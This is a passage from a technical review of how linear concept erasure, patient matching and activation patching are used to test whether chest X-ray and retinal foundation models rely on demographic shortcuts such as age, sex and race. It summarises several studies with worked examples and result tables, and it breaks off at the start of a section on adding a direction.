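new x = x − [c′S⁻¹(x − m) / c′S⁻¹c] c

In the example with correlated features, if we measure both features from their overall averages, LEACE replaces the first with 0.6 times the second, which is the value one would expect from the second feature alone. Ordinary projection replaces it with 0. If the groups are equally large, the average squared change is 0.89 with LEACE and 1.25 with projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

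*LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average features. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average features, so every group gets the same average output. Under a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average output. Guessing that shared output for every example therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

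The guarantee covers only linear predictors on the data used to compute the averages and covariances. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained linear probe must have an AUC of 0.5 on those data, so this common check provides no evidence about new patients.

The choice between such methods can make little difference to the accuracy lost after retraining. In the example, projection leaves (0, x₂) and LEACE leaves (0.6x₂, x₂), and a linear classifier can extract the same information from both. According to He and colleagues, unregularised linear classifiers also make identical predictions whether they are retrained after LEACE or after SPLINCE, an eraser designed to preserve information about the main task.

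### Twenty-four attributes in chest X-ray features

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy was lost when information about a patient attribute was erased. They used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images of 60,518 patients and six foundation models whose training data did not include MIMIC-CXR. The 24 attributes were age, sex, race, body-mass index, and 20 conditions taken from hospital diagnosis codes. They tested every attribute with each model on ten findings, including effusion and edema, for a total of 1,440 combinations.

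They erased the attribute with linear regression, predicting the features from the attribute and subtracting the prediction. For sex, this amounts to subtracting the men's average from every man's features and the women's average from every woman's. The group averages become equal, as with LEACE, but the differences among men and among women remain. The procedure requires knowing each patient's sex. They then trained logistic regressions for each finding on the original and the edited features.

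| Attribute | AUC of a linear probe | Average association with findings | Erasure cost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | (55.5% of variance) | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | less than 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read, but erasing it caused one of the smallest losses in accuracy. Heart failure was harder to read than race, but erasing it caused twelve times as large a loss. *Shortcut or Overlap?* reports a similar mismatch for photographs of the retina. DINOv2, a model trained on everyday images, encoded less age information than RETFound, a model trained on retinal images. Erasing that information lowered DINOv2's accuracy more than RETFound's on one dataset and less on another.

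How closely an attribute was associated with a finding predicted how much accuracy was lost. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. They used the absolute value of its logarithm so that doubling and halving the odds count equally. This measure explained 50.6% of the variation in lost accuracy across the 1,440 combinations. Among attributes with two groups, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points.

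The six models differed in design, training method and training images, but their properties explained no detectable additional variation. The models ranked the attributes almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.969 between every pair. With only six models, however, the analysis could have missed a contribution of up to about 2% of the variation.

Association explains only part of the lost accuracy. Age and race had about the same average association with the findings, yet erasing age lowered accuracy eight times as much as erasing race. Kim and colleagues suggest that the racial associations were concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other illnesses. The fitted relationship also did not reliably predict the loss for findings left out of the fit. For four of the ten findings, the predictions were worse than guessing the average loss.

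The accuracy losses from erasing different attributes also can't be added together. Erasing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered accuracy by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of their separate losses, because the three share directions in the features. Hospitals also assign diagnosis codes at discharge, so the X-ray itself may have contributed to a diagnosis of heart failure. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis without five conditions that doctors diagnose partly from images and found nearly the same relationship.

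A smaller check on CheXpert also found that erasing information about race hardly lowered accuracy. CheXpert has no linked diagnosis codes, so the evidence for a large drop after erasing heart failure still comes from one Boston hospital, where many of the patients were in intensive or emergency care.

### Retraining replaces the classifier under test

Kim and colleagues trained all the disease classifiers themselves, on features from general-purpose backbones. Their results describe what a linear classifier can gain from an attribute in those features. An auditor of a finished disease network needs to know whether that network uses the attribute. Retraining does not test this directly because, like the transfer test, it discards the network's own prediction layer.

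A network that detects pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung, could score well by looking for the chest tube doctors often use to treat it. Such a network might rely entirely on the tube even though its features also contain the outline of the collapsed lung. If an auditor deletes the information about the tube and retrains the final layer, that layer can use the outline instead and may do just as well. Accuracy would then barely drop, even though the original network would miss every untreated patient.

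Accuracy can also fall when the original network doesn't use the deleted information. For example, a developer may have set the prediction layer's weights so that race doesn't affect the score. A new classifier trained on the same features can still use race, so erasing race from them may lower its accuracy.

Retraining recovers part of the lost accuracy even when other information cannot fully replace what was erased. In *LEACE*'s experiment on predicting people's professions from short biographies, erasing gender from BERT's features lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%. Applying the original classifier to the edited features prevents it from learning to use other information instead, but that is a different experiment with its own difficulties.

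Erasing directions can also reduce accuracy when the directions mean nothing. To control for this in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma reassigned ages and sexes to patients at random, recomputed the directions and erased those. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing the real directions lowered AUC by 0.023 among patients matched by age, and erasing the random ones lowered it by 0.024. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like reliance on demographics. Kim and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because randomly assigned groups have almost the same averages, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

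### What survives linear erasure

Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. In the earlier example, the score was 1.5 or −1.5 in one group and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and the size of the score would still show which group an example belongs to.

Such traces are strong in medical models. After Kim and colleagues subtracted the group averages, a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, both higher than linear probes achieved on the original features. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports the same problem after using LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from CheXpert features. The table gives the AUCs for RAD-DINO, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays.

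| Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Small network, before | Small network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

Erasure barely affected the small network's ability to predict sex. It removed much more of the information about race and age, so the share that survives can differ between attributes. For BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the small network's AUC for sex fell from 0.914 to 0.794. The linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.683 for sex, possibly because the researchers fitted LEACE on single images but the probes on each patient's average features. Disease AUC fell by about 0.01 for RAD-DINO and 0.02 for BiomedCLIP.

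In Sharma's retinal photographs, age was the attribute that a small network could still predict after erasure, even though linear probes for whether a patient was at least 60 fell to chance. For RETFound on the larger of two datasets, the small network's AUC was 0.722 before erasure, 0.715 after projection and 0.721 after LEACE.

How much this matters depends on the disease classifier. A linear classifier cannot turn these traces into a difference between the groups' average scores, though its scores may still be more spread out in one group. A classifier with hidden layers could recover the attribute from the traces and use it. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their accuracy losses as a measure of linear use.

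The ranking stayed the same when five of the attributes were erased with a method that removes some non-linear information. Accuracy fell most for heart failure and age, and least for sex and race. This makes it less likely that the small losses for sex and race are an artefact of linear erasure, but the method still left some demographic information behind.

Complete erasure may not be achievable. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses one limitation of iterative projection by replacing its linear classifier with a neural network and following the network's gradients. *LEACE* notes that earlier non-linear erasers worked against the kind of classifier they were fitted to but poorly against other kinds. It conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the features, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

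### A probe can point in the wrong direction

Iterative projection assumes that a classifier trained to read an attribute identifies the features that represent it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the classifier may use features that represent only the main task, even when other features represent only the attribute and predict it perfectly.

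The proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression tends towards the same boundary if it is trained long enough on groups that a line can separate. For example, four people might each have one feature for gender and one for profession. The gender feature is positive for one gender and negative for the other.

| Person | Gender feature | Profession feature | Distance from boundary, gender feature only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
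|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The gender feature alone classifies everyone correctly, but persons 1 and 2 lie close to the boundary. Their profession features happen to agree with their gender, so giving both features equal weight moves the boundary further from them. The best probe by this criterion therefore relies on profession as much as on gender, even though profession doesn't improve its accuracy.

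Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two features. The new profession feature is the old profession feature minus the gender feature, divided by two. Suppose a classifier predicts profession only from whether the profession feature is positive. Before erasure, it makes the same prediction for two people whose profession feature is 1. If their gender features are 3 and −3, their new profession features are −1 and 2, so the classifier now makes different predictions for them because of gender, which it ignored before. A second round of erasure would remove the one remaining direction.

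Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had reason to think did not use the attribute. As in Ravichander and colleagues' control dataset, they trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the attribute, such as sentences without negation words. They then froze the classifier and applied iterative projection, which should not have changed its accuracy.

The first task was detecting contradictions between sentences, with negation as the attribute. The next two were Twitter tasks from among those Elazar and Goldberg had used, one on mentions, with gender as the attribute, and one on sentiment, with race as the attribute. The fourth was an artificial task with sentence length as the attribute. The researchers varied how often the attribute and task label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every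 level of agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60%. The artificial task's information disappeared faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the artificial task, accuracy began to drop after several rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues also ran a version in which they retrained the task classifier after every round. Accuracy fell in a similar way, and stopping early again left the classifier more dependent on the attribute than at the start. Lost accuracy therefore does not prove that a classifier used the attribute, since classifiers that had never used it lost accuracy too.

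They report related failures for adversarial training. On the contradiction task, it made a clean classifier start to rely on negation words. They also found that probes could "detect" an attribute that was absent from the features, simply because the task's features correlated with it.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism of iterative projection and changed the method. *LEACE* cites Kumar and colleagues on the damage iterative projection does to other features, and uses group averages instead of a trained probe. This works for the four people in the table. The averages for the two genders, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), differ only in the gender feature, so erasing that difference leaves profession unchanged.

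But this depends on profession and gender being uncorrelated. If people like 1 and 2 are three times as common as people like 3 and 4, the averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so the direction to erase includes some of the profession feature. Using group averages avoids errors caused by the probe, but a real correlation between attribute and task can still cause errors.

### A cost without a shortcut

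He and colleagues prove that this remaining problem has no linear solution. Suppose a disease score is on average 1 point higher in patients with the disease and depends on nothing else. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B have the disease, the groups' average scores differ by 0.4. Linear erasure requires equal averages, so it must cancel this difference, for instance by lowering every score in group A by 0.4 relative to group B. A diseased patient in A then scores on average only 0.6 points above a healthy patient in B, so the score has become worse at detecting disease.

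Their formulas predict the size of the loss. If the groups are equally large, and the score is normally distributed with the same spread throughout and has an AUC of 0.90, erasure lowers the AUC by about 0.055 when the disease rates are 60% and 20%. When the rates are 45% and 35%, it lowers the AUC by only about 0.003. The loss therefore increases with the association between attribute and disease, even for a score that detects only disease. He and colleagues tested such predictions on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces, using four foundation models, and found that the predicted losses tracked the observed ones.

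This could explain much of Kim and colleagues' main result, since their method also equalises the group averages. Heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs (edema), so features that detect edema will differ between patients with and without heart failure. Subtracting that difference removes some of the evidence for edema. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute both the association and the lost accuracy to the same visible changes in the image, and do not claim that the models rely on heart failure itself.

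The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the small drop in accuracy they found when they erased race. In the earlier MIMIC-CXR example, adjusting fully for race raised the AUC only from 0.900 to 0.902, although it caused the classifier to miss many more effusions in Black patients. Erasure would leave both versions with an AUC of about 0.897, so the drop would be 0.003 without the adjustment and 0.005 with it. An average drop of 0.0015 suggests that race adds little to overall accuracy, but drops this small cannot show whether a classifier adjusts its scores for race.

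Erasure also fails to hide the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. In the example with groups A and B, a healthy member of A now scores 0.4 points below a healthy member of B, although the two scored the same before erasure. He et al. tested for this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where 88% of images with a chest tube also showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube both among images with pneumothorax and among images without it.

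Their alternative erases only the differences between groups that remain among patients with the same diagnosis. A score that responds only to disease has no such differences, so it loses no accuracy. On the New Zealand images, this method recovered most of the accuracy that linear disease classifiers had lost under LEACE. He and colleagues designed it to protect privacy when hospitals share features. It would not fully solve the auditor's problem, because a disease that changes the image as ageing does can still share a direction with age among patients with the same diagnosis.

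## How can a demographic shortcut be told from signs that disease and age share?

If erasing age from a network's features makes a glaucoma classifier less accurate, the classifier may have been treating old eyes as diseased because glaucoma patients tend to be older. This shortcut would cause false alarms in healthy older patients. Alternatively, ageing and glaucoma may change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in similar ways, so that erasing signs of age also erases signs of the disease. In that case, the classifier would be relying on the part of the eye that an ophthalmologist would examine.

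*Shortcut or Overlap?* proposes a test to distinguish demographic shortcuts from overlap, meaning signs that disease and age share. The test compares diseased and healthy patients of the same age and sex. Sharma applied it to 12 combinations of disease, dataset and foundation model and found no overlap in any of them. This result is more convincing for chest X-rays than for photographs of the retina. It is also weaker evidence of shortcuts than Sharma suggests, because a classifier that ignores age could produce the same pattern.

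Sharma's definition of a shortcut is broader than the usual one because it covers any use of an association between demographics and disease in the sample, even if the association holds everywhere. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a rule that raises older patients' scores could work in many hospitals and still count as a shortcut under this definition.

### Do ageing and disease leave the same signs?

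Ageing and glaucoma plausibly share some signs in the eye. *Longitudinal Change in Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer Thickness and Intraocular Pressure* (2025) notes that as healthy people age, they lose retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and that glaucoma involves excessive loss of the same fibres. According to *Anatomy and evaluation of the optic nerve head* (2025), the rim of the optic disc seems to shrink with age, and a shrinking rim can also be an early sign of glaucoma.

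The signs of disease and age may overlap little in the features that matter most for diagnosis. Gobeka, Şenol and colleagues (2025), in *Retinochoroidal and Optic Nerve Head Microstructural and Microvascular Age-Related Changes*, examined 203 healthy people aged 20 to 69. The layer containing the ganglion cells was thinner in people in their sixties than in those in their forties (34 versus 40 micrometres). But the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard measure of glaucoma damage, did not differ significantly between age groups.

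Brain scans provide a clearer example of overlap. In *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*, Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022) trained one model to distinguish 718 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 718 healthy people of similar age and sex, so age could not help the model much. They trained a second model to predict age from the scans of the healthy people. Among 4,054 participants, those with higher Alzheimer's scores tended to have brains that looked older than their actual age (correlation 0.56). Alzheimer's disease and ageing shrink some of the same brain regions, so the two models' scores were related even though the first had trained on matched groups.

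Hwang and colleagues then selected the training groups using molecular markers of Alzheimer's disease and included people with these markers in the age model's training data. This encouraged the age model to rely on regions that the disease affects less, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Pairing patients of the same age and sex

A small example shows why matching can separate the two explanations. A backbone has only two features, one that rises with age and one that responds only to glaucoma. Each is on average 1 higher in diseased eyes than in healthy eyes, and within each group the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses both has an AUC of 0.84, which falls to 0.76 without the age feature. This loss of 0.08 is the same whether the age feature is higher in diseased eyes because the patients are older or because glaucoma itself raises it.

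Researchers can then pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age and train a new classifier on the pairs. If the age feature was higher in patients only because they were older, the difference disappears within the pairs, and the new classifier has an AUC of 0.76 with or without the feature. If glaucoma itself raises the feature, the difference remains, and erasing the feature still lowers the AUC by 0.08.

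Sharma's test applies this idea to real features in five steps:

1. Train a logistic regression to detect the disease from the frozen features of all patients. Erase the directions for sex and for being at least 60 years old, retrain, and record the loss in AUC.
2. Take the diseased patients in random order and pair each with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Use nobody twice.
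3. Train a new classifier on the pairs alone, recompute and erase the two directions, and retrain. The loss in AUC is the matched cost.
4. Randomly reassign age and sex among these patients and measure the cost of erasing the resulting directions. Do this 20 times and subtract the average from the matched cost. The remainder is the excess cost.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 20 different random pairings.

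Step 4 subtracts the accuracy lost by erasing meaningless directions. In one chest X-ray model, for example, erasing the real directions from age-matched pairs lowered accuracy by 0.0096 and erasing the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.0016, leaving an excess of 0.0080. Step 5 guards against an unusually favourable pairing.

Sharma counts a result as an overlap if the excess drop in accuracy is positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings and averages at least 0.001. If erasure lowers accuracy among all patients but the excess is zero or negative on average, or is positive in no more than 10 pairings, Sharma counts it as a shortcut. Results in between are inconclusive. The 20 pairings reuse many of the same patients, so the count measures how stable the result is, not its statistical significance. After the validation experiments, Sharma added that an excess of 0.005 or less is too small to establish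 an overlap.

### Results in twelve settings

The test covered glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and two findings in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Sharma used three foundation models for each, and the table gives the range across them. A negative excess means that erasing the real demographics reduced performance less than erasing shuffled ones.

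| Disease and dataset | Cost among all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, X-rays | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Effusion, X-rays | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

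Erasing demographics lowered accuracy in all 12 settings, and by more than erasing shuffled demographics did. The largest losses were in PAPILA, where the healthy people were younger than the patients. Matching on age removed these losses, and age and sex alone no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

Matching on age left a consistent excess in four settings: one model on ODIR-5K and all three models for an enlarged heart. Sex could still predict the diagnosis within these pairs, and the chest X-ray features encode sex almost perfectly. When Sharma also matched on sex, the excess fell to within 0.001 of zero in all four settings, and almost no pairs were lost. An auditor who matched only on age would have concluded that ageing and disease share visible signs. Auditors who erase several attributes should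 therefore match on all of them.

### Can the test find an overlap that exists?

Finding no overlap is informative only if the test would have detected overlap if there were any. Sharma therefore altered real features and labels to create cases with known answers.

The first experiment made age a better predictor of glaucoma without changing the diseased eyes. Sharma kept all 316 glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and compared them with 2,500 others, chosen either at random or with a preference for younger people. Favoring younger people widened the average age difference from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, the drop in performance among all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess drop after age matching hardly changed (0.006 and 0.005). Matching therefore removed the added association between age and glaucoma, as it should.

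In the second experiment, Sharma created an overlap between the signs of disease and age by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction. This made these patients look older to the classifier, whatever their real age. The shift is measured in standard deviations.

| Features | Shift | Cost among all patients | Excess cost after matching on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, glaucoma | 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
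| RETFound, glaucoma | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| RETFound, glaucoma | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| DINOv2, enlarged heart | 0 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| DINOv2, enlarged heart | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| DINOv2, enlarged heart | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The excess grew with the planted overlap but was much smaller than the drop in performance among all patients. Sharma attributes this to retraining, which lets the classifier rebuild much of the erased signal from correlated features. The shift also lay exactly along the direction that the test erases, which made it as easy as possible to detect. In another version, where the disease label itself depended on a patient's position along the age direction, the test did not detect the overlap at all.

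The test's false positives determine the smallest overlap it can detect. With artificial labels unrelated to age or sex, none of 12 trials met the rule for an overlap. With labels that depended on the patient's actual age, a pure shortcut, none of six trials with RETFound met it, but three of six with DINOv2 did. The false excess reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats anything smaller as undetectable. This limit may be slightly too low, because one of the false results rose to 0.006 when Sharma allowed an age difference of at most one year within pairs. These artificial shortcuts were strong, with an age difference of about 10 years between the diseased and healthy groups.

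This limit matters much more for the retina than for chest X-rays. In the retinal features, the smaller planted overlap increased the performance drop from erasure among all patients by 0.059 but produced an excess of only 0.004, which is below the limit. The real drops on ODIR-5K were at most 0.022, so a genuine overlap could account for much of them without the test detecting it. In the X-ray features, the same shift produced an excess of 0.010, compared with 0.0002 in the real data for that model. An overlap as large as the planted one is therefore unlikely in the X-ray features, at least if it lies along the erased direction.

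PAPILA is even less informative. It provided only 79 pairs matched on age, too few to match on sex as well. The excess also varied widely between pairings, from −0.041 to 0.006 for RETFound.

### A correct diagnosis can look like a shortcut

The test's two possible verdicts leave out a third explanation. He and colleagues proved that linear erasure harms even a score that responds only to disease if the disease is more common in one group. This harm also disappears in matched pairs, because the disease is equally common at every age. Sharma's rule classifies this pattern as a shortcut.

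The effect could be large enough to matter in PAPILA, where 21% of the eyes have glaucoma. If two equally large age groups had glaucoma rates of 7% and 35%, and a normally distributed score detected only glaucoma with an AUC of 0.83, removing the difference between the groups' average scores would lower the AUC by about 0.03. The measured losses were 0.032, 0.057 and 0.090, so this effect alone could explain the smallest but probably not the largest. Sharma also found that the scores of healthy PAPILA eyes rose with age, which would not happen if the classifier responded only to glaucoma.

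Cataract, a clouding of the lens that is much more common in old age, is an ambiguous case in real data. On ODIR-5K, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012, more than erasing shuffled demographics did. After age matching, the drop was essentially zero. By the rule, this would be a shortcut, but Sharma concludes that the models did not depend on age to detect cataract, because their AUCs stayed at about 0.96 on matched eyes. That conclusion is reasonable, so a drop that disappears after matching cannot by itself establish a shortcut.

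Like other tests that retrain the classifier, this one cannot show whether or how a hospital's existing classifier uses age. Training on matched pairs does not reward a classifier for learning that older people are more often ill.

### Differences that age and sex do not cover

Researchers can also apply matching to a finished classifier by changing only the patients used to test it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this with a hip-fracture classifier in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They kept the 207 fracture X-rays in their test set and chose controls increasingly similar to them.

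| How they chose the controls | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, urgency and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

When fracture cases and controls were matched on age and sex, the classifier appeared not to depend on patient demographics. But it did no better than chance once they were also matched on how the hospital had treated them. Sharma's matching does not cover hospital or device either. If older patients more often have X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, an apparent age shortcut might actually depend on the machine.

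The design of the fracture classifier made this result more likely. Badgeley and colleagues gave it only the first 10 principal components of features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner was the main source of variation in those components. They also re-examined a fracture network built by Gale and colleagues, which used more detailed images cropped to the hip. That network's AUC was still 0.99 after matching, although fewer variables were available to match on. Matching therefore does not always ruin a classifier's performance.

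A drop in performance after matching is also ambiguous. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate their risk of each finding before the X-ray, then paired positive and negative cases with nearly equal risk. After matching, their X-ray network's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion and from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax.

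The AUC may have fallen on matched pairs because the network had relied on signs of patients' medical history. It may also have fallen because high-risk patients without the finding are harder to tell apart from those with it, for example because earlier illness has left marks on their lungs. Wang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. When they reweighted the cases to make risk and diagnosis independent, instead of selecting matched pairs, the AUC fell less, and the drop was statistically significant for only 6 of 13 findings. Age matching could create the same problem, since it selects older healthy patients, whose eyes or lungs may be harder to classify.

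### Building the shortcut on purpose

An older approach avoids some of this ambiguity by creating the association in the training data and removing it from the test data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks on patients selected so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, everyone with the disease was of one sex and everyone without it was of the other. The researchers then tested the networks on patients among whom the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated, and compared them with networks trained on similar numbers of patients without the association.

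| Task and data | AUC, attribute unrelated in training | AUC, diagnosis matched sex in training |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, Michigan hospital | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Pneumonia, CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.63 |

A network that had learned only signs of disease would have kept most of its accuracy when the association disappeared. In a further experiment on heart failure, a network trained on data with such an association separated test patients by sex with an AUC of 0.92 but by heart failure with an AUC of only 0.59, so it had mostly become a sex classifier.

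Perfect agreement is an extreme condition, however. Detecting heart failure and recognising sex both gave the right answer for every patient in the training data, so the data did not indicate which was the intended task. The experiments show that networks can take demographic shortcuts, but not how often they do so with ordinary data, where the association is much weaker. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that some associations are worth learning. Older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia, so a network that uses this association may do well in other hospitals.

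How easily a network recognises an attribute seems to affect whether it uses that attribute as a shortcut, but real attributes are difficult to compare because selecting patients by race or by pacemaker changes who is in the training set and how many of them are ill. When patients were selected by race, only about 1% of the 679 training patients had heart failure. Networks recognised pacemakers with an AUC of 0.97, yet the pacemaker association did not lower accuracy, possibly because pacemakers were rare and the test set contained only 111 patients.

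Jabbour and colleagues therefore also used an artificial attribute that left the choice of patients unchanged. They slightly blurred every X-ray, using one strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. Changing the two strengths made the difference easier or harder to recognise. The second and third columns of the table give results for networks that started with weights from everyday photographs or from chest X-rays. All layers of these networks were then trained on the blurred images. Without the association between blur and heart failure, the AUC was 0.82.

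| AUC for recognising the blur | Heart failure AUC, starting from photographs | Heart failure AUC, starting from chest X-rays | Heart failure AUC, frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

A network that had already learned features for chest disease did not use the least visible blur, while one first trained on photographs relied on it. When the blur was easy to recognise, both did badly. Earlier training on chest disease therefore gave some protection only when the shortcut was harder to learn than the disease.

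The last column shows the remedy that Jabbour and colleagues proposed. They trained the backbone on chest X-rays and then on pneumonia, in data where the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. They then froze it and trained only the prediction layer on the heart failure data. This also helped with real attributes. When heart failure matched age in the training data, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. But the frozen features still encoded demographics, which the new layer could use. In the experiment on sex, the heart failure score still ranked patients by sex with an AUC of 0.84.

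In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used less extreme associations. They trained networks to detect effusion on CheXpert after dropping up to 95% of the men with effusion and of the women without it. On a test set with equal disease rates for both sexes, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) was almost the same with the strongest association (0.443) as without it (0.444), whereas Jabbour and colleagues reported large drops in performance. The few remaining exceptions may have been enough for the network to learn the signs of effusion, which are also easier to see than those of pneumonia.

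Sex may still have affected the predictions even though the average did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues used an image generator to make 16 versions of each test X-ray, combining both sexes with eight ages. Averaged over these versions, the error was 0.594 for the ordinary network and 0.699 for the one trained with the strongest association. They caution that such measurements depend on the generator being realistic and causally valid. If the generator also changes the amount of fluid when it changes a patient's apparent sex, a network that responds only to fluid will change its prediction too.

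## What do edits inside the unaltered model show?

Researchers can test a model without retraining any part of it. They change some of its features while it processes an input, let the remaining layers compute the output, and check whether the output changes. Unlike transfer tests and retraining after erasure, this method keeps the model's own prediction layer, so it comes closer to testing whether that model uses the information in those features.

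Edits of this kind have removed most of the racial and gender differences from some language models' hiring decisions, which is strong evidence that those differences depended on the edited features. Showing that an edit changed only the information about race is much harder. An edit can also create features that no real input would produce. An edit that has no effect may have missed other places where the model holds the same information.

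### Swapping features between two inputs

In activation patching, researchers copy features (also called activations) from a model's run on one input into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store the features from one part of the model during this run and insert them at the same point while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part of the model matters for recalling where a landmark is.

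Researchers can also swap a single direction and leave everything else alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the features for the two inputs, then

new b = b + (v′a − v′b) v

In the earlier example of colours and shapes, the shape direction is (1, −1) divided by √2. Patching the component along this direction from the cross at (1, 2) into the circle at (2, 1) gives (1, 2), which leaves the colour score, x₁ + x₂, at 3. If a network instead computed the score 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the same patch would lower its score from 3.5 to 2.5, so that network uses shape and the colour network does not.

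### A network that counts objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares patching with probing in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers. The network cuts an image into square tiles and computes a list of 768 features, called a token, for each tile. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others and provides the input to the prediction layer. The researchers trained the network on artificial images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted them without error.

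Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A, in the same place. The researchers copied tokens from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying B's token in an early layer changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected, but the results in later layers were stranger.

| Token copied | Effect on the answer | Accuracy of a linear probe for the count |
|---|---|---|
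| Object A, middle layers | changes from 1 to 2 | low but rising |
| Object A, final layers | none | above 90% |
| CLS, middle layers | none | about 90% |

Both images contain A, so A's token could change the answer only if it held some information about the rest of the image. That information was imprecise. When the first image had three objects and the second had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's token from the first to the second in the eighth or ninth layer raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

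Swapping object tokens in the final layers had no effect partly because of the network's design. The prediction layer depends on the CLS token, so the count in an object's token can't affect the answer once the tokens have stopped exchanging information. Swapping the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers. After a swap in the middle layers, later layers may still have added information from the object tokens, which described the original image. A swap can therefore fail because the original information remains elsewhere in the model.

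The pattern held in 20 pairs of images, but all the tests used one network and a very simple task. The probes had only about 750 training images, which may have lowered their scores in the middle layers, although the same number was enough for high accuracy in the final layers.

### Adding a direction

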